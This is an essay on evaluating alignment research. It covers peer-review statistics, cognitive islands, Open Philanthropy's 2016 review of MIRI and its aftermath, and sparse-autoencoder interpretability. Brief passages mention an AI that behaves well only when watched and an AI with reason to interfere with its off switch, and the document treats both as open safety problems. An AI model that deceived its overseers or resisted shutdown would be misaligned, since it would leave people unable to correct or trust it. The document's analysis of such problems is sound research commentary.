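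The most novel 1% of papers had 57% higher odds of ending up among the most cited 1% in their subject than similar papers that combined nothing new. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of getting there, a highly novel one has only about a 1.6% chance. But highly novel papers also had 15% higher odds of ending up in the least cited tenth.

When Wang and colleagues counted citations over less than three years, highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be in the top 1% most cited. They became more likely to be there only from the fourth year. Highly novel papers also had 95% higher odds of being highly cited by other fields, but they had no significant advantage in their own field even after fifteen years. A funder who consults only a project's closest colleagues may therefore be asking the people least likely to recognise its value.

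Reviewers can be wary of novel research before it begins. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues had 142 faculty members at a medical research university evaluate 150 grant proposals. They assigned the proposals at random, which rules out the explanation that novel ones went to harsher evaluators. Proposals that were one standard deviation more novel ranked 4.5 percentile points lower on average. Ranking novel proposals somewhat lower may be reasonable, since novel papers often fail to attract any interest, but it can also keep promising ideas from being tried.

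The longest delays belong to papers that bibliometricians (people who study citation records) call sleeping beauties. These go almost unnoticed for years and then suddenly become popular. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, searched for them among 22 million papers. On a graph of a paper's yearly citations, they draw a straight line from the year of publication to the year of its peak, and then add up how far the paper fell short of the line:

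B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t and ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year. A paper whose yearly citations rise by two each year, from 0 in year 0 to 20 in year 10, stays on the line, so its B is 0. A paper that gets no citations until year 10, when it gets 20, has a B of 90.

Ke and colleagues found that delays in recognition range continuously from short to very long, with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Many papers became influential more than fifty years after publication, often in another discipline. Papers by famous scientists can also be recognized late. One of the most extreme cases in physics is the paper in which Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen set out their paradox about quantum mechanics.

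Such stories are rare. According to *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019), a paper with few or no citations in its first five years has about a one in a thousand chance of becoming a sleeping beauty. The exact figure depends on how long the paper must go neglected and how sharply its citations must then rise, but most papers that nobody cites stay uncited. Neglect is therefore a poor sign of hidden merit, and a researcher who says that the field ignored Einstein too has given no reason to think their own work is an exception.

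### How much a favourable review is worth

Suppose 10% of the contributions in a field matter, and reviewers praise half of those and a tenth of the rest. Out of 1,000 contributions, 100 matter, and the reviewers praise 50 of them. They also praise 90 of the other 900. So of the 140 contributions they praise, 50 (36%) matter.

Someone who backs only praised work picks important work 3.6 times as often as someone who picks at random, but is still wrong almost two times out of three. Half of the important work is among the 860 contributions that the reviewers did not praise. It is hard to find there because only about 6% of those contributions are important.

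The result depends heavily on how common important work is. If the reviewers are just as accurate but only 1% of contributions matter, the share of praised work that matters drops to about 5%. Nobody knows the figures for alignment research, and people who disagree about how much of it matters should also disagree about how far to trust a favorable review.

### Researchers who rate each other

The calculation assumes that the reviewers have some ability to recognise important work. In a mature field, one can check this against their achievements. Checking is harder in alignment, where nobody has yet built an aligned superintelligence and researchers get much of their standing from the opinions of other researchers, who got their own standing the same way.

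Participants in a forum discussion about alignment research called this "eigen-evaluation", in which a researcher counts as good if good researchers think so. The name comes from the eigenvector, a set of numbers that keeps its proportions when they are mixed by a fixed rule. PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages, uses the same idea and treats a page as important if important pages link to it.

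Two camps are enough to see how this can go wrong. Suppose that camp A gives 95% of its esteem to its own members and 5% to camp B, while B keeps 90% and gives 10% to A. A camp's esteem counts in proportion to its standing, so standing moves between them until A loses as much to B as it gains. If a and b are their shares, this happens when

0.05a = 0.10b

so A ends up with two thirds of all standing and B with one third. The starting point makes no difference. If they begin equal, A has 52.5% after one round, 63% after ten, and gets ever closer to two thirds.

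Swapping the two figures, so that A gives 10% to B and B gives 5% to A, leaves A with one third of the standing, even though neither camp's papers have become better or worse. The figures might have changed because A's members started reading more widely, or because B's stopped going to A's workshops. The rule also rewards camps for ignoring their rivals. If A gave B nothing and B gave A 10%, A would eventually have all the standing.

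Real reputations don't follow an equation, and B might give A 10% because A's work is better, in which case A deserves its position. But an outsider who sees only the final standings can't tell whether it does. Counting how many respected people admire a researcher doesn't help either, because those people gained respect through the same process.

The participants in the discussion disagreed about the remedy. One wanted better ways for researchers to evaluate each other's work in public, arguing that popularity will distort the field's judgement as long as so little of the work has to pass a practical test. Another thought that an official ranking would be easy to game and would encourage people to follow the crowd. This objection is strong against a single score but weaker against written criticism, because readers can examine the critic's reasons.

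One comment proposed finding old results that researchers now consider progress and checking what people thought of them at the time. The answer would be worth knowing, but this method compares the community's earlier opinion with its later one, so it has the same weakness as counting citations.

### Cognitive islands

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen asks when someone without expertise can find an expert. This is easy if the expert's work has results anyone can recognise. For example, a person who knows nothing about engines can tell whether a mechanic has got the car to start. Nguyen calls such domains "obvious" and calls a domain "subtle" if only experts can tell good results from bad ones.

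Outsiders can still check a subtle domain if an obvious one depends on it. Few people can judge a result in particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on the field, and anyone can see that their reactors work. The philosopher Philip Kitcher called this "indirect calibration". A cognitive island is a subtle domain that outsiders can't check this way. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are likely examples.

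Outsiders can check some claims in AI safety, such as whether a certain prompt will make a chatbot give dangerous instructions. But if researchers claim that a training method will keep a far more capable system under control, there may be no such system to test it on, and no other field whose success depends on the claim being true. Nguyen uses the term "cognitive swamp" for domains that outsiders can check only with great difficulty, such as high-end finance before the mortgage crash. Much of alignment research seems to fit this description.

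Michael Cholbi argues that expert advice on morality is useless, because the people who need it cannot identify the experts and the experts don't need it. Nguyen replies that hardly anyone is a complete novice. If an adviser keeps challenging someone's considered views, and that person usually decides on reflection that the adviser's arguments are better, the person has a reason to think that the adviser knows more than they do. People can also trust a friend about something they are bad at judging if the friend has been reliable on related questions they can judge.

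A funder who knows a little about alignment can use the same methods, for example by keeping track of whose criticisms have changed their mind. This lets them identify experts even if they can't yet recognise an advance themselves. But it works only if their own judgement is roughly sound to begin with. Someone who starts out badly wrong will find bad arguments convincing, choose advisers who make them, and become more confident each time the advisers agree. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and stresses that it can happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest.

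A foundation whose staff believe that only mathematical theory can solve alignment might ask theorists to review its grants, and the theorists would sincerely report that the theoretical projects are the most promising. A foundation that believes only in experiments would get the opposite advice from equally sincere experimenters, and both foundations would feel that they had checked their views with experts.

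Listening to everyone equally does not reliably lead people toward the truth. In Bert Baumgaertner's computer models, it did so only if the more confident people were also more often right. Otherwise, it spread whichever beliefs people held most stubbornly.

Even a funder who has found good advisers may be unable to convince anyone else that they are good. Nguyen argues that a cognitive island can't have a "public license", a way of identifying experts that everyone accepts, as long as its inhabitants seriously disagree. This is a bigger problem for governments than for private foundations, because a regulator who appoints a panel to judge whether a safety method works has to defend the choice of members to people who would have chosen others.

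### Agreement between rival camps

If researchers who disagree about most things agree that a contribution is valuable, their agreement is less likely to come from shared assumptions. The strength of this evidence depends on how independently they formed their opinions. In the example where reviewers praise 50 important contributions and 90 unimportant ones, suppose a second group is equally accurate and judges the work independently. It will praise about 25 of the 50 and 9 of the 90. Of the 34 contributions that both groups praise, 25 (74%) are important, compared with 36% of those praised by the first group.

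If the second group repeats what the first one said, the figure stays at 36%. If it copies the first group half the time and judges independently the other half, the figure rises only to about 43%. Moderate copying therefore removes most of the benefit of a second opinion. Rival camps in alignment often read the same forums, work for the same few companies and depend on the same funders. A funder can at least ask each person for an opinion before they have heard anyone else's.

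Praise from a rival camp is stronger evidence about a contribution's importance than silence is. Suppose 10% of contributions are important, and a camp praises 20% of its rivals' important work but only 1% of their unimportant work. Out of 1,000 contributions by its rivals, it praises 20 important ones and 9 unimportant ones, so a contribution it praises has a 69% chance of being important. A contribution it ignores still has about an 8% chance, only slightly below the original 10%. A funder can therefore take a rival's praise seriously without treating a rival's silence as much of a criticism.

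It also matters what the rivals agree on, because they can agree that work is competent and still disagree about whether it is an advance. An experimenter may tell a theorist that a proof is correct and elegant while thinking it has nothing to do with making AI safe. It is better to ask each camp what the work would let them do, or stop doing, if it turned out to be right.

Requiring reviewers to agree can also count against novel ideas. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) argue in *Choose Your Moments* that such ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings, so agencies that average their reviewers' scores will tend to fund safer work. For example, a proposal that gets 4 out of 5 from all five reviewers beats one that gets three 5s and two 2s, by an average of 4 to 3.8. A funder looking for long shots might prefer the second proposal, and should at least see the individual scores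 and find out why two reviewers disliked it. If they found an error, the low scores are a good reason to reject it. If they only think the approach is unpromising, they may be repeating a disagreement between schools of thought that the funder already knew about.

### Checks from outside the field

People outside alignment can judge some questions that its schools of thought cannot settle among themselves. Mathematicians can check a proof without any opinion about AI, and security engineers can try to break a monitoring system. In 2016 a funder did something similar when it asked academics, among others, to review MIRI's research. Such outsiders get their standing from another community, so their approval avoids the circularity of alignment researchers judging one another. They are also well placed to notice the kind of novel work that, according to Wang and colleagues, its own field is slow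 to appreciate.

Outsiders may use a contribution for reasons unrelated to safety. If a training method makes chatbots more obedient and pleasant, companies will adopt it because their customers like it. Its success will show that it works on today's products, but it may still fail on a system that has learned to behave well only when someone is watching. Nuclear reactors are a good check on particle physics because they would not run if the physics were badly wrong. Before relying on a similar check, a funder should ask whether the product would work just as well if the claim about safety were false.

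## A funder's review of MIRI's research, and what followed

In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had to decide how much money to give MIRI, which had worked mainly on agent foundations since 2013. Open Philanthropy explained that few people had the background to judge this research, and that MIRI's academic reputation was little help because MIRI stood outside mainstream academia. It therefore organised its own review. Open Philanthropy published its reasons and many of the reviews, and MIRI published a reply, so readers can now compare this early verdict with ten years of later events.

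### Uncertainty about mathematics

MIRI submitted five results from the previous year and a half. Four concerned logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about things that someone could work out in principle but lacks the time or computing power to calculate. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers* (2016), one outside reviewer explains the idea with the digits of pi. Nobody knows whether the 10¹⁰⁰th digit is a 7. In standard probability theory the probability is either 0 or 1, because the definition of pi already fixes the digit. A sensible person would say about one in ten. Researchers who study logical uncertainty look for rules that give answers like this and keep them consistent, so that the probabilities of the ten possible digits add up to 1.

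Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained why MIRI cared about reasoning with limited computation in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). He expected any very capable AI to face questions whose answers it could not fully compute, including questions about what other programs will do. He didn't expect such an AI to work by proving theorems. But he thought people would struggle to make it safe unless they understood in principle how it reasoned, and existing theory covered little of how to reason under these limits.

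Two of the papers each addressed part of the problem. The paper on "inductive coherence" gave a method that respects logical relations between claims. If two claims cannot both be true, their probabilities should add up to no more than 1, even before anyone knows which is false. The other paper, on learning from delayed feedback, was about noticing patterns. After seeing many digits of pi, a good reasoner should be as confident that a distant digit is a 5 as that it is a 3. Soares did not find either algorithm very interesting alone. MIRI was interested because the simple ways of achieving the two properties did not work together.

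Attempts to combine them led to logical induction, the fifth result, which MIRI had not yet published. It resembles a betting market in which the price of a mathematical claim is its probability. The prices count as reasonable if no trader with a fairly fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If the market kept charging 30 cents for a bet that pays a dollar when a digit of pi is a 7, a trader could get rich by selling such bets, so the price must settle near 10 cents. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, but it showed that one method could have both properties.

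The fourth result on logical uncertainty was an unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy on approximating ideal probabilities with limited computing power. The remaining paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about systems that reason about systems like themselves. Suppose that a program may replace itself with a new version only after proving the new version safe, and that each new version must follow the same rule. Under Gödel's theorems, a powerful logical system cannot prove its own consistency, so the program cannot simply certify its own way of reasoning. Fallenstein and Kumar used a theorem prover (software that checks mathematical proofs) to build a chain of such systems, of any length the user chooses, in which each can trust the next.

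### The verdict of 2016

Open Philanthropy had four technical advisors: Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also recruited eight outside academics, seven of them professors of computer science and one a graduate student. The academics did not see MIRI's work on logical induction, which MIRI had asked to keep confidential. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the staff and advisors then met for a day to discuss what they had learned.

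They judged the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The results together seemed to them about what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on its own agenda, and that other research it could fund was more likely to make AI safer. The advisors strongly agreed that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning (the training of large neural networks) led to transformative AI within 20 years. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy called its judgement of the agenda's relevance tentative, and some advisors thought a well-executed version could be valuable.

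The individual reviews varied more than this summary suggests. The outside reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper guessed that about twenty people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and called the results an important milestone. One advisor thought the paper was a meaningful step toward solving a problem that practical AI systems probably wouldn't have. Another found it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but still rated it less promising than most safety research, because they expected future AI to rely on rules of thumb instead of proofs.

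Reviewers disagreed even about how hard a result was. One outside reviewer of the paper on delayed feedback thought any competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two. The other estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks to derive them, and a month or two to write a correct argument, because the central proof had gaps. MIRI later published clarifications to fill those gaps.

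The advisors also had their own research preferences. When the review form asked for better approaches to reasoning with limited computing power, one of them listed work by Christiano and Steinhardt, and admitted that the list was very biased. That bias is a reason not to treat the four advisors as neutral judges between MIRI's approach and machine learning, though it doesn't make the advisor wrong.

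Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, though it acknowledged that it could have defended any annual amount from nothing to $1.5 million. It had several reasons to give something. MIRI had explained the alignment problem early, when almost nobody else was working on it, and its staff had spent a lot of time on the review. The reviewers might also be wrong, and other funders were unlikely to support such unusual research. The size of the grant alone therefore doesn't show how much it reflected Open Philanthropy's judgement of the papers.

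### What an unimpressed reviewer shows

Before the reviews began, Open Philanthropy's Nick Beckstead asked Soares to predict them. Soares gave probabilities that an outside reviewer would find each paper good, "meh" or bad.

| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that reason about similar systems | 10% | 65% | 25% | The one outside reviewer called it an important milestone |
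| Kosoy's draft | 25% | 35% | 40% | Opinions were very mixed, counting those of the advisors |
| Inductive coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither outside reviewer was much impressed |
| Learning from delayed feedback | 8% | 57% | 35% | One outside reviewer found gaps in the proof, and the other thought it added very little |

If each paper had one outside reviewer and the reviewers' opinions were independent, these figures would imply about an even chance that none of the four would be rated good (0.90 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.92 ≈ 0.50). Soares correctly predicted a cool reception for the two papers on parts of logical uncertainty, and complaints from reviewers that the paper on delayed feedback ignored standard simplifications. His other predictions were less accurate. He thought Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was unlikely to impress an outsider, and wrote that he would be quite surprised if reviewers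 found serious technical flaws.

MIRI also argued that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they would need long conversations with its researchers to see why the results mattered. If so, a poor review is weak evidence against progress. Suppose 100 of 200 research programmes have made real progress, and a reviewer is unimpressed by 80 of those and 90 of the others. Of the 170 programmes that get a poor review, 80, or 47%, have made real progress. A poor review therefore lowers the chance of real progress only from 50% to 47%.

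If seven reviewers reacted independently and were all unimpressed, the figure would fall to about 30%. It would fall much less if they all found the work hard to appreciate because they came from the same established fields.

Critics would dispute the 80% figure. In the discussion under MIRI's 2016 fundraising appeal, Gregory Lewis doubted that good research could be so hard for experts to recognise. Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, and Dewey had spent 100 hours on the agenda, so Lewis found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing. Blaming the result on a lack of understanding, Lewis wrote, made MIRI seem "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". If only 40% of reviewers would be unimpressed by real progress, the same bad review would lower the chance of progress from 50% to 31%.

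MIRI's prediction doesn't show which figure is right, because MIRI and its critics both expected poor reviews. A group with no results would also have good reason to predict that experts would miss the point. Making the prediction beforehand shows only that MIRI didn't invent the explanation after seeing the reviews. Soares did concede something to Lewis, writing that the size of the gap with Dewey had surprised him and that he had explained MIRI's reasoning badly until late in the review.

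### One enthusiastic reviewer

Open Philanthropy changed course in 2017 and gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. That was $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the earlier grant and not far below the amount it had declined to give in 2016. Open Philanthropy said the main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom others in the field regarded as outstanding. It had not previously found anyone similarly qualified who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

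On balance, the advisors' views still left Open Philanthropy sceptical that MIRI's research was valuable. But Open Philanthropy had become more confident that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable, which was enough to justify backing it as a long shot.

One favourable review outweighed many lukewarm ones, which is reasonable if reviewers are rarely impressed. In the same illustrative figures, 20% of reviewers are impressed by a programme that has made progress and 10% by one that hasn't. If the chance of progress starts at 50%, a single favourable review raises it to 67%, while an unfavourable one lowers it only to 47%.

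However, it matters how many people the funder asked. If twelve independent reviewers examined a programme, the chance that at least one would be impressed is 72% if the programme had made no real progress and 93% if it had. Someone who knew only that at least one of the twelve was impressed should therefore raise their estimate of the chance of real progress from 50% to about 56%. The 2017 review was stronger evidence than that, because it assessed logical induction, which the outside reviewers of 2016 had never seen. But Open Philanthropy's grant announcement did not name the reviewer or reproduce their arguments, so its readers could not check whether the reviewer was enthusiastic about the mathematics or its value for safety.

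Lewis had bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable. Lewis lost, the money went to MIRI at Shulman's request, and Lewis took the result as a sign that MIRI was doing better than expected. The bet was a good way to make their disagreement precise, but it was about a funder's future opinion. Either of them could have predicted that correctly and still been wrong about whether the research would help anyone build safe AI.

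Open Philanthropy later gave MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years, including a top-up in November 2019. It saw the arguments for and against MIRI much as before, and set the amount by combining the judgements of a committee. In 2020 it gave MIRI a further $4.38 million. These grants were for MIRI as a whole, and its research was changing, so they shouldn't be read as new verdicts on agent foundations.

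### What became of MIRI's agendas

MIRI has had several research programmes, and people easily confuse them. In May 2016 it announced a machine learning agenda in addition to its work on agent foundations. In 2017 it began a third set of projects that required more engineering. At the end of that year, MIRI (2017) planned to hire about ten more research staff, mostly software engineers, while continuing its work on agent foundations. It also warned donors that most of what it tried would not work.

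The new projects aimed to find a different basis for advanced AI, one that did not depend on current methods of training neural networks and whose reasoning people could understand. MIRI kept most of this research private. In its year-end update, MIRI (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the research had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. Soares did not know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Outsiders could not tell either, because they had seen little of the research.

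Open Philanthropy's 2016 review did not cover the 2017 projects, which did not yet exist, so their failure does not confirm its verdict, though it is sometimes taken to. The failure does count somewhat against the ability of MIRI's leaders to choose promising research, but it is much weaker evidence about agent foundations, which continued. In the same update, MIRI named two pieces of public work from that agenda as its most interesting of the year. One was Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. The other was infra-Bayesianism, in which Kosoy and Alex Appel model how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one has considered.

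MIRI's leaders then lost hope that technical research, their own or anyone else's, would succeed in time. In a 2024 strategy update, MIRI put policy and public communication above research, and said it wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. One of its researchers dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was still what MIRI could do best in the longer term. By the end of the year, MIRI (2024) had concluded that alignment research had gone "far too slowly" to prevent a disaster.

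The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. In its newsletter that month, MIRI (2024) said it had considered keeping the team as an independent group under its financial umbrella but had decided to part ways. A staff member added in the comments that the leadership no longer had enough hope in this research to support it, though the commenter was still glad it existed. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) described the team as "eliminated" and reported being out of work for over a month.

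Its former members and others have continued the agenda with less institutional support. Appel joined a sister project of ALTER Israel (2024) that supports mathematical work related to Kosoy's. Demski found funding for 2025 and 2026. In January 2026, Demski reported in *Understanding Trust Project Update* on two papers, four mentees and plans to supervise more. The papers concern how an agent can trust a modified version of itself, a problem closely related to the one Fallenstein and Kumar had worked on. Demski hoped that a new theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat would help researchers define agency and alignment mathematically.

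*Theory*, part of a review of AI safety research in 2025, lists ten papers under agent foundations, four on agents that modify themselves and six on Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. MIRI (2025) still supported a small amount of alignment research, but its updates page for 2026 is mostly about policy and AI news. People in the field are therefore still working on the questions that Open Philanthropy reviewed, though MIRI, which made those questions prominent, has mostly moved on to other work.

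### Was the work competent?

The 2016 reviewers were mostly right about the papers they read. Soares agreed that the two papers on parts of logical uncertainty were not very impressive, and MIRI had to repair one of the proofs. The reviewers also recognised the strength of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, although two of the three who reviewed it doubted it would be useful. Their mixed opinions of Kosoy's draft were understandable because it was unfinished. A revised version appeared in a logic journal in 2020.

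The reviewers were less successful at judging how good MIRI's researchers were. The comparison with an unsupervised graduate student was a poor guide to a group that had just found logical induction. But most of the reviewers had no chance to consider that result, and Open Philanthropy had said it would remain uncertain about it until MIRI wrote it up. MIRI's request for confidentiality therefore explains part of the mistake and limits how much credit MIRI can claim for having been underestimated.

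The selection of papers was another problem. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff and wanted to avoid papers that Christiano might have helped to write. It also chose not to review a paper on how agents can learn to predict one another, which Soares thought had at least a 40% chance of pleasing an outside reviewer. Soares later said he would have submitted different work if the aim had been to show technical skill. Lewis found this a surprising error, because the technical quality of MIRI's work was already a well-known concern. Both complaints are fair. The result of reviewing a few papers depends on who picks them and why, and MIRI and Open Philanthropy had not agreed on what these papers were supposed to show.

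### Was it relevant to making AI safe?

In 2026, Open Philanthropy's judgement of the research's relevance looks better than its comparison with a graduate student. Deep learning now produces the most capable AI systems, so the scenario in which the advisors expected agent foundations to be least useful has become much more likely. The twenty years they mentioned do not end until 2036, and the success of deep learning does not by itself show that the mathematics is useless. But to help soon, a result now has to help with trained neural networks.

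Soares thought the research could matter even though most people were working on machine learning, because basic research could influence which kind of advanced AI came first and might lead people to build systems whose reasoning they understood. This has not happened so far. The 2017 projects were a more direct attempt to find a basis for such systems, and MIRI gave up on them as its main focus. Soares had also set a very ambitious goal for 2020, a full mathematical account of an ideal agent that is part of the world it reasons about. MIRI's update that year announced no such account. This supports the view that progress was slow compared with what MIRI thought it needed, though missing such an ambitious goal is not damning.

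Open Philanthropy had also judged that other research was more likely to reduce the risk, though, and that comparison is harder to check. MIRI has since become pessimistic about its own research and almost everyone else's. Its leaders would probably say that, as they had feared, the world chose a kind of AI that nobody knows how to make safe, and that the popular alternatives to their research have not solved the problem either. If they are right, agent foundations may have had little effect and still been no worse a bet than other research. Nobody can settle this until researchers find out whether methods that work on today's models also work on systems much more capable than people.

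MIRI's main reason for turning to policy was a lack of time, so its change of strategy is not an admission that the advisors were right. A research programme that needs thirty years is a poor choice for someone who expects a catastrophe in ten, even if every problem it studies is important. Someone who expects to have thirty years, or who thinks governments will slow AI down, could accept everything MIRI says about its lack of progress and still want to fund the mathematicians.

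### Had MIRI found better questions?

MIRI's best defence is that the reviewers measured the wrong achievement. Soares told Lewis that the proof in the paper on delayed feedback took less than a week. He was impressed by Garrabrant's earlier progress from a vague sense that existing theories could not handle reasoning about themselves to two precise requirements that simple methods could not satisfy together. The review form included a question about how long another researcher would need to derive similar results. A reviewer who answers it is judging how hard the problem is after someone else has stated it clearly.

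In an email that Soares published with his comments, Yudkowsky argued more broadly that progress in AI safety mostly consists of getting clearer about problems. One example was going from joking that it would be dangerous to hold the off switch of a powerful AI to noticing that nobody knows how to design an AI that has no reason to interfere with its off switch. Yudkowsky considered Stuart Armstrong's proposed solution to this problem a great improvement on the joke, even though it did not work. He expected the most useful ideas in the field to be so simple that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think anyone could have had them.

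This may be true, but it makes it difficult for MIRI to lose the argument, because a hard proof would show that its researchers are talented and an easy one could be evidence of a deep insight. Clear questions can also be the wrong ones. One outside reviewer saw no reason why the properties in the paper on inductive coherence were the right ones to want. An advisor objected that they concern what a system will eventually do given unlimited time to think, whereas a real AI has to act after a limited time, when it could still be dangerously overconfident. Soares replied that he was using simple models to fill basic gaps in the understanding of reasoning, and admitted that the choice of gaps depended on mathematical intuitions that were very hard to pass on.

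Logical induction is the best evidence that those intuitions were worth something. When one outside reviewer predicted that the paper on delayed feedback would not lead to significant future work, MIRI already had the confidential result that grew out of combining it with the other paper. Within about a year, that result had impressed an outstanding researcher from outside MIRI. Garrabrant's two requirements were therefore a productive way to state the problem. The evidence that they were good questions is stronger for mathematics than for AI safety, because it is much harder to point to an AI system that logical induction has made safer.

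The reviewers could have noticed some of this in 2016. One advisor said the conflict between MIRI's two ideas of good reasoning was perhaps more interesting than the paper under review, and could imagine it leading to something exciting. Soares had told Open Philanthropy beforehand that he counted the two papers as a single result, and that a strong computer scientist who saw them together would probably be at least a little excited, but the outside reviewers assessed them separately. Open Philanthropy could easily have asked one of them to read both papers and say whether the conflict was important.

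## Agendas that were narrowed, absorbed or revived

Few people outside MIRI ever worked on agent foundations. Mechanistic interpretability was far more popular. It had grown in five years from a handful of researchers to hundreds by July 2025, when Robert Wiblin interviewed Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Less than five months later, Nanda's team announced that it had turned away from the field's most ambitious aim. Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026.

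### Reading a network like source code

In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic compared their work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. If people could do this with a language model, they might explain its known safety problems, find new ones and perhaps anticipate problems in future models. Some even hoped to reverse-engineer a model so fully that they could say for sure it contained no deception, as Nanda (2025) describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

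Work on tiny networks suggested that the idea was feasible. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network did addition on a "clock" with 113 hours, where 112 + 3 = 2. The network had learned in training to turn each number into an angle, combine the angles with trigonometric identities, and read off the answer.

Larger networks were harder to read because of neurons that seemed to do several unrelated jobs, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons, known as superposition, explains this by treating each feature as a pattern across many neurons. For example, two neurons can store three features:

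cat = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), boat = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron responds to all three, so its activity alone is ambiguous. Someone who knows the patterns can still recognise a car from the two numbers together, as long as few features are present at once.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller model that tries to find these patterns without anyone labelling them.

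1. Researchers run the original network on a large amount of text and record its activity at one point as a list of numbers, x.
2. An encoder turns x into a much longer list, f, of how strongly each candidate feature is present. It sets negative values to zero.
3. A decoder multiplies each feature's strength by that feature's pattern and adds up the results. This gives x̂, an approximation of x.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the patterns to reduce the loss:

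loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

5. Researchers read the passages that activate a feature most and give it a name. They can also strengthen the feature inside the original network and see how its behaviour changes.

The first part of the loss measures how badly the approximation fits, and the second discourages the model from using many features at once. λ sets the balance between them. Suppose one description of x uses 20 features and has an error of 4, another uses 60 and has an error of 1, and every active feature has a strength of 1. If λ is 0.1, the losses are 6 and 7, so training favours the shorter description. If λ is 0.05, they are 5 and 4, so it favours the longer one.

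The formula doesn't determine which description is closer to how the network works, so a team can keep improving the trade-off between error and the number of features without learning whether its features are the right ones.

### Excitement and early doubts

In October 2023 Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which applied the method to a language model with a single layer. A rater scored each neuron and feature out of 14 for how understandable it was. The typical neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not guess what it did, while the typical feature scored 12. In May 2024 Anthropic reported finding millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers strengthened it, the model brought up the bridge in almost every conversation.

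Other laboratories then took up sparse autoencoders. In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind listed its interpretability team's two main goals as scaling them to larger models and studying their basic science. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, a leaflet for general readers, explained that the method uncovers how a model represents ideas like friendship, screwdrivers and Paris, but that this lets people work out what a model is "thinking" only to a limited degree.

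There were also public doubts about sparse autoencoders. In July 2024, Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a language model's activity at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's approximation usually makes the model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a computation through several layers requires several of these approximations, which may make the damage worse.

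Bushnaq thought that many people outside the field had missed this because of how papers reported their results. Leo Gao, another researcher, agreed that one popular measure gave misleadingly large numbers. It compares the approximation with deleting the layer's activity, which damages the model severely. Suppose a model's prediction error is 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the approximation and 12 with the activity deleted. By this measure, the approximation recovers 98% of the performance, although a rise from 2.0 to 2.2 can be a serious loss in a good model.

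Nanda replied that people did not know how to evaluate the quality of sparse autoencoders, but guessed that the autoencoders could be useful anyway. An outsider reading this exchange in 2024 could have learned that a supporter and a critic of the method both thought the field lacked a good measure of success, while much of the field's effort was going into the method.

### The results of 2025

In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) listed problems the field still had to solve, including the errors that sparse autoencoders make when they approximate a network. The large group behind the paper came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and other institutions, and included some of the method's main developers.

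In March of that year, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a practical test in which they tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were not in the detector's training examples. The standard tool for this is a linear probe, which learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each number in the network's activity. The team had expected a detector built from a few understandable features to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples.

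The linear probes performed almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector using only one autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. With about twenty features, it fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Adapting the autoencoders to conversations closed only about half of the gap. Probes trained on the autoencoders' approximations also did worse, so the autoencoders seem to have lost information the task needed.

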